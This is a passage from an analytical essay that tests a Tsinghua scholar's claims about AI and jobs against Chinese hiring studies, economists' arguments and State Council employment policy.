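Shen Wei (2026), a language scholar at Central China Normal University, makes a more realistic suggestion for such workers in a China Youth Daily commentary, *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* ("Softening the Blow of AI Replacement, Releasing New Momentum for Jobs"). Because new jobs may be in other regions and industries and need other skills, he recommends helping people move into related occupations that use their experience, rather than telling everyone to switch to algorithm development. He also argues that workers shouldn't bear the burden of the change alone, whereas Shen Yang's advice is almost entirely about what individuals should do.

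His third recommendation is to combine AI skills with a grounding in the humanities, which Shen Yang expects to become the scarcest resource of the age. University students can most easily act on this, by choosing courses like his. He didn't explain why such knowledge would be scarce or how an employer would recognise it. He also said that AI can replace skills but can hardly replace creativity, although the AI-written ending was the part of his prize-winning story that impressed him most.

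Finally, he told people to use AI's lower costs to start a business, whether a local service or a content company. In the October interview, he gave the example of Qingqing, a woman who couldn't program. She posted an idea for an app called Xiaosenlin (小森邻) in March 2026 and got 3,000 likes. She built a first version with AI in a month, then brought in a professional programmer. They gained 60,000 users and raised their first outside investment after two months of development. Shen also cited He Jing, by then an associate professor, who fills every development role on a research platform with nearly 300,000 users. Shen concluded that one-person companies have become viable.

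Shen uses both projects to test his own ideas about software, and he gave no figures for people who tried the same thing and failed. Qingqing also needed the programmer in the end. The advice suits people with savings or a partner's income to fall back on, and they will face more competitors as the cost of starting falls for everyone. The advice is also an odd remedy for job losses in software, because if two people can now run a product that once needed ten, the founders do well by not having to hire the other eight.

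### How fast he expects jobs to change

Shen has been much more definite about the speed of the technology than about jobs. His laboratory added OpenAI's o1 to his two turning points as a third milestone. Yin's slides date o1 to 12 September 2024, seven months after Sora. Three launches by one company, picked afterwards, are too few to establish that progress is accelerating, though the shorter gap may suggest it. In October 2026 Shen went further and said that machines will for a long time produce mathematical knowledge faster than people can understand it.

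The statements found from Shen about jobs give no dates and no estimate of how many jobs China will lose. In the March interview he said that the benefits will spread "gradually", and that people will eventually be free from working to survive, which he called a historical necessity. He didn't say how long that would take. He comments often, so he may have given a dated forecast elsewhere, but Lin Fan's figure of two to three years is not a forecast by Shen.

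The missing dates also make it harder to reconcile what he said in March and October. In October he argued that AI, clean energy and robots together are ending capital's centuries-old dependence on the physical and mental labour of ordinary people to make money. If so, it is hard to see why employers would create more new jobs than they destroy. The two statements could both be true if a period of new jobs is followed by one in which most people no longer need to work for a living. Shen has not set out such a sequence, and a worker choosing a career would need to know how long the first period lasts.

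Speed also depends on policy. According to Shen Wei, the State Council's general office called in a recent opinion for AI to be used first in dangerous work and jobs that are short of staff, and for caution about the scale and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. Shen Wei also wants employers to warn affected workers in advance and try out a buffer period before people lose their jobs, because old jobs may disappear before new ones exist. If automation removed a group of jobs in two years and new demand took five years to create others, workers could go three years without work, even if Shen Yang turned out to be right about the total number of jobs.

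## How his claims compare with Chinese labour-market evidence

Researchers have compared Chinese hiring before and after generative AI arrived. Their results are relevant to three of Shen's claims: that machines take over standard tasks first, that employment does not end, and that new work outweighs lost work. The evidence on the first claim is fairly good. The other two are about the total number of jobs, which hiring data measure poorly.

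### Which work shrinks first

He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026), of the Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing, wrote the study that found a larger fall in routine hiring. They took 7,339 advertisements from 2022 and 2023 on the recruitment site Zhaopin and gave each occupation an exposure score adapted from an American index. They tested whether the number of openings per advertisement fell more in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect all occupations equally, such as a slow month for the whole economy.

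He and Li report a fall of 20.31% in routine occupations and 6.62% in the rest. Each figure is the fall for one extra point on an exposure scale that runs from about −1.8 to 1.9, so neither means that all routine hiring fell by that much. They worked in logarithms, and exact conversion gives about 18% and 6%. Their finer breakdown is more informative:

| Type of work | Examples | Estimated effect per point of exposure (log scale) |
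|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | Secretaries, basic customer service | −0.250 |
| Non-routine mental: analysing information | Industry research, investment analysis | −0.248 |
| Non-routine mental: people and complex decisions | Senior management, counselling | −0.010, not significant |
| Routine manual | Basic assembly, warehouse sorting | −0.129, not significant |
| Non-routine manual | Nursing, on-site repairs | +0.063, not significant |

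Shen's first claim therefore holds for office work, with investment analysis as the one large exception. That work is not routine, but the estimate for analysts is as bad as the one for secretaries.

In *AI时代的中国劳动力市场* (2026) ("China's Labour Market in the Age of AI"), a team at ShanghaiTech University found something similar with far more data. The team used 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026, or 116 million different advertisements once it had removed duplicates. It reduced these to 65,200 standard tasks and requirements and had the language model GPT-5.5 score each on thirteen characteristics. It then checked which characteristics went with a rising or falling share of hiring between the last quarter of 2023 and early 2026.

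Of the thirteen characteristics, whether a language model could do the work alone best predicted decline (correlation −0.47), ahead of whether the work was routine. Manual skill (+0.55) and the need to be on site (+0.53) were correlated with growth. Shen's claim would fit the data better if "standard" meant "a language model can finish it unaided".

Both studies also found the heaviest losses in junior posts, but Shen's five steps of demand upgrading don't distinguish between junior and senior posts. In He and Li's routine occupations, the estimate was −0.25 for posts requiring less than a year's experience and close to zero for the others. ShanghaiTech's team found the worst declines in posts requiring one to three years' experience and in those paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, while exposure made almost no difference to hiring of people with five to ten years' experience. The team calls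 this an "entry trap", in which companies now give a model the documents, data entry and standard messages they used to train newcomers on.

He and Li's study has three weaknesses. China abandoned its zero-Covid controls in December 2022, the month their "after" period begins. Reopening probably lifted hiring in restaurants, travel and other face-to-face work with low exposure scores, which would make office hiring look worse by comparison even without AI. They also measured the number of people sought in each advertisement, so a company that stopped advertising jobs drops out of the data. And they excluded internships and campus recruitment, through which many graduates find their first job.

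ShanghaiTech's comparison starts a year later, so reopening distorts it less. But the comparison is between autumn hiring and hiring from January to April, when factories recruit after the Spring Festival, so part of the apparent growth in hands-on work may be seasonal.

### Hiring and employment

ShanghaiTech's team also estimated how much hiring AI had prevented. It used the last four months of 2023 as its baseline and compared exposed occupations with on-site jobs that language models barely affect. The gap was 2.6% in 2024, rose to 30.1% in 2025 and fell to 16.9% in early 2026. The team thinks companies panicked in 2025, sometimes cutting more than the models could take over, and later rehired for redesigned posts. By the end of 2025, the estimated shortfall had reached about 9.05 million openings.

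It would be wrong to count these missing advertisements as lost jobs. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and ten are hired. If it cuts hiring by 30%, it hires seven people and ends the year with 97 employees, a 3% fall in employment. If only seven people leave because jobs elsewhere are also scarce, employment doesn't fall at all.

Employers may also advertise jobs they never fill. Online job sites under-represent manual work and small counties, as ShanghaiTech's team acknowledges, and vacancy data miss people who start working for themselves. The gap ShanghaiTech reports is also relative, so it widens if hiring of carers and repair workers grows while hiring of clerks stays level.

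Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, described the same pattern from the employers' side. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), she said that companies prefer to freeze or reduce outside hiring rather than lay off existing staff. Overall employment and unemployment rates remain stable, and many people who lost jobs in small layoffs soon found new ones.

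Chen Qin, the chief data scientist on the ShanghaiTech project, made a broader claim. Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026), a release from the university, quotes him as saying that "in the long run, there is no systemic unemployment crisis". This agrees with Shen, but it is Chen's judgement about the future. The job advertisements in his data end in April 2026 and, by his team's account, do not measure total employment.

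Nothing so far contradicts Shen's claim that employment will not end, but that claim is easy to satisfy, since most people keep their jobs even in a very severe recession. A hiring freeze can also do a lot of harm without changing the national unemployment rate much, because the people it harms have not yet started work.

Young people in China were already struggling to find work before AI could have had much effect. According to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in mid-2023, nearly double the 2019 rate. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure and later replaced it with one that excludes students, which reached 18.9% in August 2025. The two figures are not comparable, and neither isolates the effect of AI, but they show that the hiring freeze reached a group with few other openings.

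### How much more output it would take

For new work to outweigh lost work, either people must buy much more of what an occupation produces or its workers must find something else to do. The first condition is simple to calculate. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and people do the rest, each unit of output needs 1 − *s* of the former hours. To keep total hours level, output must grow by a factor of:

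1 / (1 − *s*)

For the office worker with a score of 0.67, this is 1 / 0.33, or about three times the present output. Shen's team treated its 60% for secretaries as a share of work. Reading its other rough estimates the same way gives the following:

| Occupation | Share of work automated | Output needed to keep hours level |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Teacher | 50% | 2 times |
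| Accountant | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Designer | 70% | 3.3 times |
| Factory worker | 80% | 5 times |

Clients might well order three times as many posters if they became cheap, but companies seem less likely to need two and a half times as many sets of accounts.

How much more people buy depends on price. If wages make up the whole price and customers get the full saving, automating 67% of the work cuts the price by 67%. Hours then stay level if the price elasticity of demand is 1, meaning that sales triple when the price falls to a third. If wages are only half of the price, the price falls by about a third, and sales must still triple to keep hours level. That takes an elasticity of about 2.7, which is very high. The software and any checking of its output also cost money, so the elasticity needed is even higher.

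Chinese company data fit this reasoning. *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳* (2024) ("AI Adoption and Firms' Employment") measured listed companies' use of AI in general from their annual reports. Companies that adopted it employed more people, but only where demand responded strongly to price and the technology was capable and suited to the business. Competitors in the same industry that did not adopt it employed fewer. A company can therefore triple its output by taking customers from others, so its growth doesn't show that the occupation has gained jobs.

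The evidence for new occupations is thin. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) cites a 789% year-on-year rise in new AI-related job postings on the career network Maimai between January and July, but without a starting number we can't tell how many postings were added. ShanghaiTech's team found very few new job titles. Hiring for language-model algorithms and robotics grew a little, but older specialities such as recommendation and risk control shrank, and algorithm jobs as a whole declined.

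The team found many redesigned jobs, which supports the fourth step of Shen's argument, that employers will rebuild posts around new demand. About 21 million openings, 18.6% of the total, combined duties that used to belong to separate posts. The most common growing combination, improving a manufacturing process and checking quality, appeared in 465 occupations. Yicai reports that the university describes these posts as the market's main source of new growth. But a company that merges three specialised posts into one adds a new kind of job to the data while employing two fewer people. The 21 million figure therefore measures reorganisation, and testing Shen's claim about the balance of jobs would require a count of the posts that the new ones replaced.

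### Whether people can move in time

Shen's case depends mainly on people moving to other work, and the speed at which AI spreads affects how many can. Xing Ziqiang, chief China economist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, told a Shanghai conference in September 2026 that steam, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, which gave workers two or three generations to adjust. AI may spread in about ten years. Beijing News (2026) also reported his view that AI first makes experienced people more productive, while entry-level jobs may be the first to disappear.

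An invented example shows how much the speed of automation affects job losses. An industry has 100 workers spread evenly over forty-year careers. AI takes on 67% of the work and output does not grow, so the industry needs only 33 people. If this happens over thirty years, 75 of the original workers retire and the industry has to hire eight new ones. If it happens over ten years, only 25 retire, and 42 of the remaining 75 must find other work even if the industry hires nobody. To keep all 75, the industry would have to increase its output by 8.6% a year for ten years, to about 2.3 times the present level.

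Shen cites earlier technological revolutions as grounds for optimism. Part of the adjustment in those revolutions happened as older workers retired and their children took up different work, so fewer people had to change occupation in middle age.

Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a related objection in 2024. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he wrote that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and may not even belong to the same generation. He expected the time between losing one job and finding another to grow. His 2025 article *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* ("Guiding AI to Create More and Better Jobs") adds that the new jobs may be fewer than the jobs lost, as well as coming later.

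One of the five routes Cai described in 2024 is almost the same as Shen's demand upgrading: productivity rises, tastes change, and new kinds of consumption create jobs nobody had imagined. Another route leads to less productive industries with lower pay and less formal contracts. Shen's argument covers the first of these but is little help to people who end up on the second.

By June 2026 Cai expected broad disruption. In his article for the Central Party School's newspaper, which Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026) translates, he wrote that displacement would spread from average white-collar skills to the highest expertise, and then to manual work as AI combines with robots. He still thought that new jobs could eventually outnumber lost ones. He saw incentives as the obstacle, because a company profits at once from replacing a worker, whereas the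 benefits of creating jobs often go to society and arrive later. Unlike Shen, he thought government must change those incentives before new jobs can outnumber lost ones.

Cai has also called AI's effect on employment highly uncertain, according to Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), so his forecast, like Shen's, is not a measurement.

Data from He and Li suggest that moving may already be getting harder. For each point of exposure, the number of applicants per opening rose by about 6.4 in non-routine occupations and 5.5 in routine ones. Advertised pay also rose, by about 8% and 3% respectively. He and Li infer that people are leaving routine work for better-paid non-routine jobs, but companies are not opening more of those jobs. However, they counted applications and did not follow individuals. If they are right, a worker could take Shen's advice, learn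 the right skills and still not get a job.

### The case for services

Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave the best argument for Shen's position at the same conference as Xing. He said that AI replaces abilities, not occupations, and called services humanity's "last moat". He argued that a machine pays for itself when it repeats one task thousands of times, such as sweeping a floor. In elderly care or a restaurant, many requests are rare and irregular, and each ability added to the machine raises its cost. A person can therefore remain cheaper there even if a machine could do the work.

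Lu's argument is stronger than Shen's list of human qualities because it doesn't depend on machines lacking warmth or judgement. It would be weaker if one general-purpose robot could learn many rare tasks cheaply, since Lu assumes that each new ability adds to the cost.

The hiring data support part of this case. Work that needs people on site has grown, and He and Li found almost no effect on jobs involving people and complex decisions. However, ShanghaiTech's team scored its growing combinations of duties much higher than older ones for on-site work and manual skill, but much lower for dealing with the public (by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1). Employers seem to want people who can fix a machine and take responsibility for the result more than people who provide the personal attention that Shen expects to be in demand.

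Services can also absorb only a limited number of people. Cai warned in 2024 that jobs of this kind would not keep growing indefinitely. Xing described an economy with strong supply and weak demand, and wanted the state to support spending on services and childcare. If households are short of money or afraid of losing their jobs, they will save the money they gain from cheaper goods, and demand upgrading will stall at its third step.

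Shen's own school at Tsinghua has since published an argument much like his. On 28 November 2026 the School of Journalism and Communication and the technology company Alibaba issued a report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and on employment. According to Economic Daily (2026), it expects three kinds of work:

- **"AI+":** technical posts, on the scale of a million
- **"+AI":** existing industries strengthened with AI, on the scale of ten million posts
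- **"-AI":** services that depend on human feeling and relationships

The last group is close to the care, teaching and personal services on Shen's list. The newspaper quotes his colleagues Shi Anbin and Su Jing but does not name Shen, so the report should not count as a statement by him. It also does not establish whether AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, because the "+AI" group consists largely of existing work done with new tools, and the newspaper gives no figure for "-AI" jobs or for jobs lost. Alibaba also sells AI agents and benefits if the public believes they create work.

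### What the state asks of employers

Shen expects the gains from AI to spread gradually through society, and most of his practical advice is for individuals. But those gains may be slow to reach workers. In the early decades of British industrialisation, output per worker rose much faster than wages, a period economists call the "Engels' pause". Wang Song, a Central Party School lecturer quoted by Yicai, regards such pauses as temporary and attributes them to the way people organise production, not to the technology.

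The State Council's general office (2026) shares some of Shen's hopes. Its opinions, dated 16 October, promote open-source projects, cheap AI tools for small firms, start-ups and more personalised services. But it also aims to slow displacement. It urges caution in labour-intensive industries, and encourages companies to try out the advance warnings and buffer period that Shen Wei favours and to help affected workers change jobs. If a project needs market-access approval and could cause heavy job losses, officials are to assess the employment risk during the review. Local authorities are to offer displaced workers guidance, training and job recommendations.

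The opinions set out more for employers to do than Shen does, though much of it is voluntary. They set no length for the buffer period and no penalty for companies that ignore it. The point on income distribution mostly concerns pay for AI specialists and other highly skilled people, and it proposes no new tax or transfer to share the gains with those who lose work.

The protections also fit layoffs better than the hiring freeze that Zhang described. A company can warn its staff, but it can't warn the graduates it won't hire because it doesn't know who they are. Unemployment benefit goes to people who have paid into the insurance fund, and someone who has never had a job usually hasn't. The opinions mainly offer this group training and help with starting a business, which is close to Shen's advice.

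Cai would go further. He argues that it is becoming too hard to identify in advance who needs help, and wants much lower thresholds for social security, a more generous minimum living allowance and an unconditional basic pension for all older people. The allowance could reach a graduate who has never been hired, provided the new threshold is based on her own income, not her parents'.
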